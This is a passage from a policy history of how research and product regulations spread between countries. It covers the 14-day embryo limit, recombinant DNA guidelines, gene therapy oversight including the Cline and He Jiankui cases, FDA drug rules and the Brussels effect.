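Matthews and Gallego Marquez conclude that countries which adopted the limit did not go on to create a dedicated regulator. That is broadly right, with some exceptions. When Australia's federal parliament legislated in 2002, it created a committee of the NHMRC to license research on surplus IVF embryos. Western Australia's *Human Reproductive Technology Act 1991* set up a council and a code of practice and regulated some research. Canada's 2004 Act provided for a national agency, but the Supreme Court struck down much of the agency's remit in 2010 and the government closed it two years later, although the ban on keeping embryos past 14 days stayed in force.

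Elsewhere, governments tended to give the job to a body they already had. The Netherlands sends embryo research proposals to a central committee defined in an earlier law on medical research. In France, the Biomedicine Agency issues the licences. Both countries require permission in advance, as the HFEA does, but neither puts fertility clinics and embryo laboratories under one specialist inspectorate.

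Most other countries also left out the part of the Warnock Report that had most divided its committee, the proposal to let scientists create embryos for research. British law allows this, but of the eight other countries that Matthews and Gallego Marquez list with a 14-day limit, only Sweden also lets scientists fertilise eggs for that purpose. Most of the rest confine research to embryos that patients created for IVF and then donated. Spain bars scientists from fertilising eggs for experiments but does not bar other techniques, such as cloning.

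### Why a number is easy to copy

A time limit can fit into almost any legal system. A parliament can add one sentence to a criminal statute, or a ministry can add it to a guideline, without hiring or funding inspectors. To copy the HFEA, a country would have to decide who sits on the authority, what it may license, how often it inspects and how clinics can appeal, and those choices would depend on how the country already runs its hospitals.

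Compliance is also fairly easy to check. Laboratories record when they fertilise embryos, so anyone with access to the records can count the days. The primitive streak provides a second test that does not rely on the records, although recognising it takes training and its timing varies a little between embryos. A rule that allowed only necessary experiments would be harder to check, because two honest committees could easily disagree about whether an experiment is necessary.

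Countries can also agree on the 14-day limit without agreeing on the reason for it. A country concerned mainly with pain can accept it because the embryo has no nervous system at that stage. One concerned more with individuality can accept it because an embryo can split into twins until about then. A government that wants to avoid both arguments can call the limit a compromise. A legislature that copied a full theory of the embryo's moral status would have had to defend that theory.

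Above all, for decades the limit did not stop any research that scientists were able to do. Before 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and few had managed more than seven. As Greely writes, "It is easy to promise not to do something that you cannot do." A limit of three days would have stopped work on embryonic stem cells and met far more resistance. Switzerland adopted the same kind of rule as Britain but set the limit at seven days, which is long enough to derive stem cells and rules out most research that might become possible later.

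### The United States, where scientists follow a limit that is not federal law

The United States, where the 14-day limit was first proposed, has no federal statute that sets it. The 1994 panel repeated the recommendation, but since 1995 Congress has barred NIH from spending money on research that harms or destroys embryos, whatever their age. Federal law sets no time limit for privately funded work, so American scientists take the 14 days from guidelines. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended the limit in their guidelines on embryonic stem cells. Matthews and Yang (2019), in *A Survey of Policies Guiding Human Embryo Research in the United States*, trace this unofficial limit to the 1979 report.

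The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a scientific society with more than 4,000 members, also promoted the rule. It issued its first guidelines in 2006. Like the British Act, the 2016 edition prohibited growing a human embryo past 14 days or the formation of the primitive streak, whichever came first. The society cannot punish anyone, but universities, funders and governments use its guidelines, especially in countries without a comprehensive law.

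Until 2016, no one could grow human embryos long enough to break the 14-day limit, so it was impossible to tell whether scientists were obeying it. That year, one group in Britain and another in the United States grew embryos to about day 13, and both destroyed them because of the limit. Continuing would have been a crime in Britain. The American group faced no equivalent federal penalty but stopped out of respect for the international guidelines. One experiment cannot prove that every American laboratory would do the same, but it is better evidence of a working norm than the previous 37 years of observance.

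### How much of this Britain can claim

Britain's strongest claim to influence is that it turned the 14-day limit from a recommendation into a norm. The American recommendation had produced no law in five years, and Matthews and Gallego Marquez conclude that scientists came to treat 14 days as a norm only after the Warnock Report. British practice then showed that research could continue under a fixed limit backed by criminal penalties. Warnock pointed out that other countries had put the limit into their own legislation. Texts from Sweden, Spain and Canada fit this account, and New Zealand's officials were certainly reading the report.

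Professional guidelines cannot explain the earlier statutes, because the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) issued its first guidelines in 2006, after Australia, the Netherlands, China and Canada had all adopted the limit. The guidelines probably matter more for how scientists behave in countries without a clear rule, such as the United States, France and Israel, and they may have influenced later laws.

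Scientific advances that all these countries faced explain much of the timing. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, two years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. Many of the rules in the table date from the following decade, and several have stem cells or cloning in their titles. Those governments would have needed some rule on embryo research even if Britain had not had one. Britain's rule and the earlier American reports affected which limit they were likely to choose.

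Learning can explain only part of that choice, because until 2016 the limit had never stopped an experiment and there was little to learn about its effects. Emulation explains it better. A ministry that adopted 14 days could tell its critics that serious committees in two countries had settled on the same number and that Britain had written it into law. The HFEA played little part in the limit's spread. Spain had legislated before the HFEA existed, and the rule other countries copied was mostly the work of the committee that had proposed it.

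## Attaching rules to research funding: recombinant DNA and the first gene therapy trials

Countries that copied the 14-day limit had to enforce it themselves. A research funder can enforce a rule without a law by making it a condition of its grants, as NIH did from 1976 with the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA. The Guidelines also covered NIH-funded research in other countries, though NIH could waive them where the host country had its own rules (Teichmann 1983, *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research*).

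Scientists also carry a funder's rules abroad informally, through joint projects, journals and the foreign students they train. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) reports that many Mexican scientists had trained in the United States, and that Mexico adopted the American rules. For recombinant DNA, these informal routes seem to have mattered more than the grants.

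### From a voluntary pause to the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment because he could not tell what would happen if the bacterium escaped. By 1973 other scientists could join DNA from different sources fairly easily, and the chairs of a conference in New Hampshire warned the US National Academy of Sciences that the resulting hybrids might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

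The academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the academy's journal, asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The committee also called for an international meeting and asked NIH to set up a group to write rules. NIH created that group, the future RAC, in October 1974, according to a National Academies timeline.

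Scientists faced no penalty for breaking the pause, and some Europeans distrusted it. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, said in 1975 that one person had accused the Americans of setting up a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring the technique while others held back (quoted in Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). By July 1975, when about a hundred scientists met in Oxford, some had reportedly resumed work.

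The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The Congressional Research Service (1982) puts attendance at 150 scientists, and almost a third came from outside the United States. They agreed that the work could resume under two principles. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises these as building containment into the design of an experiment and matching the strength of the containment to the estimated risk. The participants urged scientists to follow the meeting's proposals until national bodies had written codes.

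The RAC spent the rest of 1975 turning these principles into detailed rules, and NIH issued them on 23 June 1976. The rules combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, each with its own laboratory practices, equipment and building design. Biological containment meant choosing bacteria and carrier DNA that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Researchers used a list to look up the containment their planned experiment needed.

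Even the looser 1980 version of the Guidelines prohibited work with genes for the most potent toxins, the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, and experiments with more than ten litres of culture. Universities and institutes that took NIH money also had to set up biosafety committees to check their own scientists' work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that NIH policy requires these committees to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution.

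At first the Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to extend them to everyone, but none passed. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH had "no illusions" that the world would follow, because scientists live under different national laws.

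### Britain's case-by-case system

Britain started at almost the same time. Within weeks of Berg's letter, the government's research advisers appointed a working party under Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge. It reported in January 1975, in time for Asilomar, and recommended that the research continue, with a safety officer in each laboratory and a central advisory service. A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams of the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote a code of practice, which the government published in August 1976.

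The British code also had four levels of physical containment, but they did not match the American ones. Britain had no equivalent of P1, its Category I was stricter than P2, and its Category III fell between P3 and P4. The codes differed more in who chose the level. The Williams Report gave only a few examples and left each decision to a new national committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which weighed the experiment, the laboratory's facilities and the training of its staff. The committee could build up a kind of case law and change its advice as knowledge improved, whereas NIH had to revise its guidelines. The British code did not ban any experiment outright.

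GMAG had 19 members, including eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists representing laboratory workers and four representatives of the public. Like the RAC, it gave advice, but its advice had legal support because a 1974 workplace safety law let government inspectors enter university, company and government laboratories. Britain could therefore oversee private companies, which NIH could not. Companies disliked showing their plans to a committee whose members might work for competitors. Members with such ties left the discussion, which sometimes left GMAG without its experts.

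### Which countries followed which rules

Much of western Europe took advice on which of the two systems to adopt from the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists that several governments paid to run fellowships and courses. Two members of its advisory committee on recombinant DNA, John Tooze and Sydney Brenner, had followed the RAC's drafting sessions. In February 1976, before NIH had issued the final text of its guidelines, the committee recommended them for all of western Europe except Britain. Hans Georg Zachau, a German member, argued that Europeans could not arrive at anything substantially different.

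The Williams Report upset this plan. EMBO's committee compared the two systems and left each country to choose, while the European Science Foundation, which national research councils ran, recommended the British one. Russell went through the responses of 32 countries, and his notes on the 30 other than Britain and the United States give this picture:

| Main source of the rules, about 1980 | Countries |
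|---|---|
| American | Brazil, Hungary, Israel, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland |
| British | Denmark |
| A combination, usually of American and British | Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Taiwan, West Germany |
| No rules, or no clear source | Austria, Finland, India, Iran, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Yugoslavia |

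Of the 30 countries, 21 took at least part of their text from American rules and ten from British rules. Sweden and the Netherlands are both in the first row, but Sweden initially planned to use the British code, and a Dutch commission recommended it with some American additions. Both countries had turned to the American rules by about 1980. Some of Russell's entries give little detail, especially those for Poland and Taiwan.

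Berg's letter and the Asilomar meeting alarmed scientists in many countries at once, so many governments would probably have written rules without an American example. Canada's Medical Research Council circulated a draft before NIH had finished its own. But several countries clearly copied the content of other countries' rules. Australia took its physical containment levels from Britain and its biological ones from the United States, a combination its committee could hardly have invented independently.

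American grants explain little of this. Hungary made the American rules legally binding on its laboratories, probably not because of NIH's money. Most governments, like NIH, attached rules to research funding, but they used their own money. Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia all relied at least partly on control of domestic research funds. Canada's council also took responsibility for the safety equipment that its rules required, which removed a complaint that scientists made elsewhere. Governments looked for other ways to control companies that grants could not reach. An Italian advisory group proposed refusing patents on products of unapproved experiments.

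Countries often combined the American text with a British-style committee. The United States had so many laboratories that NIH thought one body could not practically vet every experiment. Poland had only three laboratories doing such work in 1980 and the Netherlands seven, so a central committee could review each proposal, as Britain's GMAG did. The American list was useful because scientists could apply it without a body of past decisions. The HFEA's structure had spread much less than the 14-day limit, but a committee of unpaid experts costs far less to set up than a licensing inspectorate like the HFEA.

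### Pressure to loosen the rules

European scientists also influenced the American rules. After EMBO's committee met in February 1976, Weissmann wrote to NIH that the evidence did not justify making its draft stricter. The journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence at the time as a kind of "veto power".

Fredrickson thought that the Guidelines clearly needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. In November 1977 EMBO's committee called for much looser rules, and both the committee and the French authorities approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory. The United States required P4, the strictest level, for the same work. Tooze argued for relaxing the rules at an NIH hearing that December, and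 the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules still barred.

NIH and EMBO then held a workshop at Ascot, England, in January 1978. The virologists there concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. NIH accepted most of their recommendations. The revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979 and, by Teichmann's estimate, lifted restrictions on about a third of recombinant DNA work. EMBO's committee endorsed the revisions for western Europe and warned that countries with stricter rules would put their own scientists at a disadvantage.

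Competition therefore spread the looser rules more directly than it had spread the original ones. The relaxation also had a scientific basis. EMBO's own experiment, whose results came in after the revision, tested recombinant molecules carrying DNA from a mouse virus. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less infective. Governments were both learning and competing, and the record does not show which mattered more.

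### Martin Cline and the reach of an American grant

In 1980 Martin Cline, an American scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested how far NIH's conditions reached. He wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells, and in May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to try this on patients with sickle cell disease. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, he treated two patients with another inherited blood disease, thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. The committee later refused permission because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

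The fullest record is the Departmental Appeals Board's decision on Cline's appeal, *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). A hospital committee in Israel had approved a plan that did not involve recombinant DNA, and the head of one clinical division in Italy had agreed orally to a similar one. Cline then used recombinant genes in both countries because he thought they were more likely to work and no riskier for the patients. He told the Israeli doctors by telephone after returning home.

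NIH found that he had broken both its recombinant DNA rules and the federal rules on human subjects. It withheld $162,283 of continued funding from one of his grants. For his other work, it required prior approval of any recombinant DNA project, proof of committee review for any new study on humans, and a copy of the findings for whoever assessed his future applications. The board upheld the penalties in August 1982. Its decision describes the loss of one grant and conditions on the rest, although some later accounts, including the article *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, state that he lost all his federal funding.

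The grant that NIH cut was for research on mice, and Cline had only just applied for it when he treated the patients. A funder can therefore punish a scientist by withdrawing money unrelated to the breach. NIH had narrower authority over the experiments themselves, because Cline paid for them mostly with non-federal money that UCLA administered, though he had used NIH support in the early stages. He did not dispute that the Guidelines applied. A scientist who used no NIH money for work abroad would have had a stronger argument that they did not.

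The penalties came after the two patients had received the cells, so the funding condition could deter such experiments but not block them. But Israel had adopted the NIH Guidelines, and its review committee tried to apply them, asking both UCLA and NIH beforehand whether they covered the proposed treatment. The rules failed in Israel because Cline had misdescribed the experiment. In Italy, the treatment faced hardly any review.

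### The RAC's review of gene therapy

Gene therapy gave the RAC a new purpose just as fears about laboratory work were fading. In 1982 a presidential commission suggested that the committee might review plans to put new DNA into patients, and the RAC agreed. It appointed a working group of 15 people: four laboratory scientists, three doctors, three ethicists, three lawyers and two specialists in public policy. One of the ethicists was LeRoy Walters, who had worked on the American embryo report of 1979. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) describe the group's drafting in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Cline's experiments made the group's first meeting, in October 1984, more urgent.

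The group wrote "Points to Consider", a document setting out what researchers had to address when they submitted a trial. It limited the RAC to therapy on somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, and excluded changes to the germ line (eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them), which the patient's children would inherit. Three members drafted the passage on germ-line changes over lunch on 1 April 1985. The final wording was that the RAC "will not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations".

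NIH made the document an appendix to its Guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded. Private sponsors could choose to submit their trials. In 2015 the NIH director, Francis Collins, cited the passage on the germ line among his reasons for refusing to fund gene editing in human embryos. The passage stayed in force until 2019, when the RAC's oversight of gene therapy ended.

The first trial to pass through the system was designed to track patients' immune cells, not to treat disease. Steven Rosenberg, a cancer researcher at NIH, wanted to mark the cells with a foreign gene. As he recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, the committee's first vote was split, and NIH's director insisted on a unanimous decision. On 9 December 1988 the RAC approved the trial by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. A lawsuit by the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin delayed it until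 May 1989.

The first treatment trial began at NIH on 14 September 1990. According to Eubios' *Gene Therapy OLD News*, doctors treated a child with ADA deficiency, an inherited disease that disables the immune system, as soon as the FDA gave final approval. An NIH trial therefore needed both the RAC's consent and the FDA's approval, since the FDA's legal power applied regardless of who funded the trial.

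Researchers abroad took an interest in the RAC's judgement. The agenda for its December 1992 meeting included a proposal to review a European gene therapy trial (NIH, 1992). NIH (1997) later reported that private organisations, "both national and international", had chosen to follow its Guidelines, but it did not name them.

### What Britain took from the RAC

The British government appointed its own committee on gene therapy under Sir Cecil Clothier, a lawyer, and laid the committee's report before Parliament on 16 January 1992, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of debates. The Clothier Committee favoured a new body that would review trials without statutory powers. In February 1993 the government agreed to create the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee on those terms and promised to keep the need for legislation under review. Hansard (1993) also records that Clothier's committee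 had by then approved a first proposal.

This system closely resembled the American one. Both countries had an expert advisory committee examine each proposal, and both considered somatic therapy acceptable sooner than germ-line therapy. Their reasons for caution about the germ line were also similar. Clothier told a 1993 conference, described in the *Paterson symposium 1993* report, that his committee had distinguished the two because too little was known about the consequences, and that more knowledge might make germ-line therapy easier to contemplate. The RAC had left the same possibility open eight years earlier with the phrase "at present".

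The American document came first, and British specialists could easily have read it. Some borrowing is therefore likely, especially of the line between the two kinds of therapy, but neither the minister's answers nor Clothier's remarks credit the RAC. Britain also had its own precedents for voluntary review. GMAG had advised on recombinant DNA since 1976, and the Medical Research Council's voluntary licensing body had overseen embryo research before the 1990 Act. Clothier defended the voluntary approach by arguing that new techniques begin in the hands of a few people of high integrity and attract abusers only as they spread, so the law should wait until the scope for abuse is clear.

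Britain did not copy NIH's practice of attaching rules to its own grants. The health department handled the matter instead, and its new committee covered the ethics of trials.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had studied and worked at American universities, where he had ample opportunity to learn the norm that Cline had broken and the broader norm against altering the germ line. NIH had no grant to withhold from him. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision, so Chinese funders had no grant to withhold either.

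China's health ministry had already barred the genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction in 2003, the same year it adopted the 14-day limit. But the ban was a technical standard with no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on the general offence of practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

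China then wrote the prohibition into its Criminal Law. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has been an offence, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. China had the norm on paper for 15 years before a breach led it to attach a specific penalty.

In December 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee to examine the scientific, ethical, social and legal challenges of editing human DNA, according to WHO's *Human genome editing*. The committee reported in July 2021. It judged heritable editing still too risky and wanted WHO to take a leading role, according to Gizmodo's *Genetically Modified Babies Are Still a Bad Idea, WHO Committee Concludes*. It also proposed that researchers make all studies of human genome editing public and that people have a way to report unethical or unsafe work, according to TRT World's *WHO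 committee calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021).

These proposals address a weakness in both cases. NIH learned what Cline had done only after he had treated his patients, and several American scientists knew of He's plans before the twins were born. But WHO cannot compel scientists to register their studies, so a public register would restrain someone like He only if hospitals, journals and funders refused to deal with unregistered work.

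## Attaching rules to market access: medicines, cosmetics and gene therapy products

NIH could attach conditions only to its own funding, but a regulator that controls which products may enter a country can set conditions for any company that wants to sell there, wherever it is based. No prescription drug can legally be sold in the United States until the FDA has found it safe and effective, whether the manufacturer is Swiss or American. The FDA also inspects foreign factories that make drugs for American patients. Carpenter (2007) argues in *Reputation and Power* that this veto has worldwide effect because drug companies make their largest profits in the United States.

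When the regulator of a large market attaches a rule to market access, foreign companies that want to sell there change their products or research to comply. If one version is cheaper to make than two, they sell the same version everywhere, so customers in other countries get a product that meets a rule their own governments never made. Those governments may later write the rule into law, sometimes because companies that already meet it want their local competitors to bear the same cost.

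### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this process the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU makes most of its rules. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that only the EU could exert such influence across many areas of law, from privacy to the environment, without other countries' cooperation. She distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside Europe, from a de jure effect, in which foreign governments adopt similar laws. The EU's AI Act relies on the same control of market access.

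In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction has to meet:

- **A large market.** Its consumer market must be big and uniform enough that few global companies can afford to give it up.
- **Regulatory capacity.** It must have institutions able to write rules and enforce them.
- **The will to be strict.** It must choose demanding rules. Bradford thinks the United States had the market and the institutions but, from the early 1990s, mostly lacked the will.
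- **Targets that cannot move.** Consumers stay where they are, so companies have to come to them. Capital can go elsewhere, which makes strict financial rules easier to escape.
- **Production that is hard to divide.** Companies must find it better to follow one rule everywhere than to make a different version for each market.

Companies may sell one version of a product everywhere because a second would cost too much without the savings of large-scale manufacture. Treating markets separately may also be technically awkward, as when an online service would have to handle Europeans' data differently. In a merger it may be legally impossible, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some companies could make two versions but prefer a single brand, or do not want to tell some customers that they get less protection than others.

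A mid-sized country can choose to write strict rules and create a regulator to enforce them, as Britain did for embryos when Parliament set up the HFEA. Its ability to hold on to those it regulates depends on who they are, because patients mostly stay put while laboratories and investors can leave. Whether companies will make a single version for every market depends on the product. But the country cannot give itself a large market, so a company that wants a single version will design it for the largest strict market and may skip a smaller country that asks for more.

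### The American drug law of 1962

The FDA's influence on medicines predates the Brussels effect by decades. A 1938 law required companies to show the agency that a new drug was safe. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing it, kept asking for more data. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW, a public health news service. More than 8,000 infants were affected worldwide.

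Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to base the proof on well-designed clinical trials. The law also tightened control over research. Previously, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a company could distribute an experimental drug freely to qualified investigators as long as it was labelled experimental.

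FDA regulations of 1963 divided the research into phases. Broadly, a company first gives the drug to a small number of people to look for harm, then to a modest group of patients to find a dose and signs of benefit, and finally to a large group to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company has to submit its plan before starting. A foreign company that wanted American approval therefore had to follow American rules years before it could sell the drug.

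Other countries adopted parts of the system over the following decades. The dates below come from Carpenter's book, as summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist.

| American practice | United States | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard application for approval | 1955 | West Germany 1961, Japan 1962, European Economic Community 1965, France 1967, Britain 1971, China 1985, Australia 1989–90 |
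| Phased trials to a set protocol | 1963 | Britain 1963, European Economic Community, Netherlands, Norway and Sweden 1975, West Germany 1978, Australia 1989–90, China 1999 |
| Guidelines for clinical evaluation | 1971 | Britain 1974, European Economic Community 1975, Japan 1992, China 1999 |

Thalidomide makes this table harder to interpret because it shocked many countries at once. *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* credits it with inspiring both the American amendments and similar laws elsewhere. Britain introduced its first controls in the same year as the American regulations, so it had little time to copy them. The shock explains why governments acted, but the American example probably explains more of what they did, since a government that only wanted safer drugs didn't need to divide trials into the same phases. Governments were also learning in the strict sense,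 because legislators could see that American patients had largely escaped a disaster that struck countries where industry ran its own checks.

The average time needed to develop a drug in the United States rose from 8.1 years in the 1960s to 14.2 years by the 1980s, mostly because of stricter regulation. American companies complained of a "drug lag" behind Europe. By 1992, European regulation was also influencing the American system. That year the FDA adopted the European practice of charging companies for reviews, and it used the money to make decisions faster.

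In 1990 American, European and Japanese regulators and their industries' trade associations founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). According to *ICH*, a page by Germany's medicines regulator, BfArM, it aimed to remove differences between the three markets' technical requirements for developing drugs. By 2003 the ICH had produced nearly sixty guidelines, on matters such as toxicity tests. The three sides also agreed on the Common Technical Document, which standardised the paperwork for drug applications. Each regulator still reached its own decision on every drug. In 2015 the ICH became a legal association under Swiss law (ICH 2021), and it is now called the International Council for Harmonisation.

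### Why a large market is not enough

Many political scientists have explained influence of this kind by the size of a country's market. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, objected that a big market gives a government only potential power, which its regulators have to put to use. To do that, regulators need what Bach and Newman call regulatory capacity, which consists of expertise, institutional coherence, and the legal power to punish, up to shutting a company out of the market.

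The argument is that a foreign company's incentive to obey a country's rules depends on how much it expects to lose by breaking them. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods a year in one country, where the regulator would catch and exclude it one time in ten if it broke the rules. Its expected loss is $10 million. A second country buys only $50 million of its goods, but the regulator there would certainly exclude it, so the expected loss is $50 million and the company has more reason to obey the smaller market's rules.

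Bach and Newman (2008), in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, tested the idea on two closely related industries. The figures for medicines contradict the simple argument that a larger market gives its regulators more influence. In 1990 the EU accounted for 37.8% of world sales and the United States for 31.1%, yet the FDA was the dominant regulator. By 2003 the American share had risen to 49.1% and the European share had fallen to 27.8%, even though the later figure includes the countries added by EU enlargement. Yet over the same period European regulators gained an almost equal voice in setting international standards.

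Europe led in cosmetics from the start. The 1938 American law required cosmetics to be safe, but it let the FDA approve only colourings before sale. In 1976 the American industry set up a voluntary panel to review ingredients, and the European Community adopted a directive with lists of permitted, restricted and prohibited ingredients. A scientific committee later advised on the lists, which prohibited nearly a thousand substances after a reform in 2003. Western Europe's share of the world market in 2006 was modestly larger than North America's, at 29% against 21%, and the United States was still the largest single national market.

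The European rules spread by both of Bradford's routes. Many American companies found it cheaper to use European formulas worldwide than to make different products for different markets. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay adopted the European definition of a cosmetic in the late 1990s, and China banned many of the substances on the European list in 2007. The ten countries of ASEAN, the South-East Asian association, adopted a cosmetics directive in 2003 that imported the EU's ingredient lists directly, after the EU had sent experts to help draft it. The EU's market was not the only influence there, because ASEAN officials also got a ready-made scientific system and training in how to use it.

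The comparison has two limits. First, Congress could have given the FDA power over cosmetics and chose not to, so the American weakness looks as much like a lack of will, Bradford's third condition, as a lack of capacity. (In 2022 Congress gave the agency more authority, including the power to order recalls, but still no general power to approve cosmetics before sale.) Second, both markets are very large, so the comparison shows that capacity can decide which of two similarly sized markets has more influence, but not that it can make up for a small market. The best evidence on that point is Canada, a small market with a long record of regulating cosmetics. It was included when the leading regulators formed a cooperation group in 2007, while China and Brazil, much larger markets with newer regulators, were not. Canada's capacity gained it a place in the group, but other countries did not copy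 its rules.

### Why it matters who builds capacity first

When an industry becomes international, a regulator can use only the staff and powers it already has. The FDA had spent half a century building its own expertise before the drug trade globalised, whereas Britain and Germany had relied on industry reporting until thalidomide. For some decades the FDA had no foreign counterpart of equal standing to negotiate with, so it applied American rules to foreign companies.

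Bach and Newman generalise this into three cases. If neither of two large markets has a capable regulator, companies coordinate among themselves. If only one market has a capable regulator, that regulator pushes its rules onto the other market. Regulators cooperate seriously only when both are capable. Even then, the early regulator has an advantage because its rules continue to apply if the talks fail, so the latecomer has to offer it a better outcome than keeping them.

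Europe's slow progress fits the account fairly well. A 1965 directive required member states to regulate medicines formally but let each decide how. A 1975 procedure allowed a company to submit one country's approval to others, but governments used its exemptions to stall. The EU created a central medicines agency only in 1993. The ICH had begun three years earlier, so the agency cannot have been the reason the Americans joined the talks, although national regulators and a joint committee already existed. American industry's complaints about delay may have mattered as much.

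The same sequence occurred in one small area of cosmetics regulation. Regulators made little progress together until the United States responded to European efforts by setting up a body to assess alternatives to animal testing. Cooperation on that subject then worked better than on the rest of cosmetics regulation.

An early lead can also become harder to overturn once detailed drafting begins. In *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* (2015), Lall found that early proposals for international banking and accounting standards were hard to dislodge because experts had already put so much work into them. Lall adds that first movers can be companies as well as countries. Large companies with close ties to officials often get involved early, while smaller companies from the same country arrive late. This probably applies to medicines too, since industry associations helped to found the ICH.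 A standard that looks American or European may partly be the standard of the biggest manufacturers.

### Gene therapy products

China became the first country to approve a gene therapy for sale on 16 October 2003, when its drug regulator approved Gendicine, a modified virus that carries a working copy of the tumour-suppressing gene p53 into head and neck cancers. The approval was based on a randomised trial with 90 patients. According to *The feasibility of gene therapy*, tumours disappeared completely in 64.7% of patients given Gendicine with radiotherapy, compared with 20% of those given radiotherapy alone. Doctors have since treated more than 30,000 patients with Gendicine.

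Going first gave China no influence over other regulators. Gendicine won no approval in other major markets, and in 2008 the FDA turned down Advexin, a similar American product, according to *Recombinant Human Adenovirus-p53 Therapy for the Treatment of Oral Leukoplakia*. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* links the refusal to worries about adenoviruses after Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer, died in an American trial in 1999. It also found no sign that Gendicine's maker had sent its data to the FDA. China had adopted phased trials only four years before approving Gendicine, so foreign regulators had little experience of its judgement, and a company content to sell in China had no need to seek approval abroad.

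Europe's first approval came in 2012, for Glybera, a treatment for a rare inherited disorder of fat metabolism. *Turning genes into medicines* (High, 2020) calls its launch a disappointment. The approval rested on thinner evidence than China's had. *Gene therapy enters the pharma market* reports that half the patients in two early trials, with eight and 14 patients, reached the target for lower blood fats, but the improvement then wore off. The approval covered the whole EU, but national health systems decide what to pay for. French assessors judged the benefit too small to justify reimbursement, and German assessors did not recognise a benefit, according to *Early Insights from Commercialization of Gene Therapies in Europe*. The company priced Glybera at $1.1 million per patient, treated one person commercially and withdrew the product in 2017.

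The United States was the last of the three to approve a gene therapy. In August 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment made by altering the patient's own immune cells outside the body. Later that year it approved Luxturna, which delivers a gene directly into the eye to treat an inherited form of blindness. Some accounts call Luxturna the first American gene therapy because they count Kymriah as a cell therapy. The EU approved Luxturna in 2018. By 2017 the RAC had been reviewing gene therapy trials for decades, but it had no say over which products could be sold.

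The order of approval therefore explains little about whose standards spread. Regulators worldwide now use trial methods derived largely from the American system and the ICH, but they disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* (Verma and Arora, 2026) compares the rules of the United States, the EU, Japan, Brazil, Russia, India, China and Mexico. Four gaps recurred in all eight, including the lack of a standard way to validate potency tests, which check that a batch of the product does its job.

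Even the two leading agencies, the American and the European, often differ on early approvals, which let a company sell a drug on preliminary evidence if it promises to collect more. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* identified 18 gene therapies that received an early approval between 2015 and September 2025. Eight went through the American programme and 11 through the European one, so only one product went through both. This overlap understates how often the agencies agreed, because a product with an early approval from one may have had a full approval from the other.

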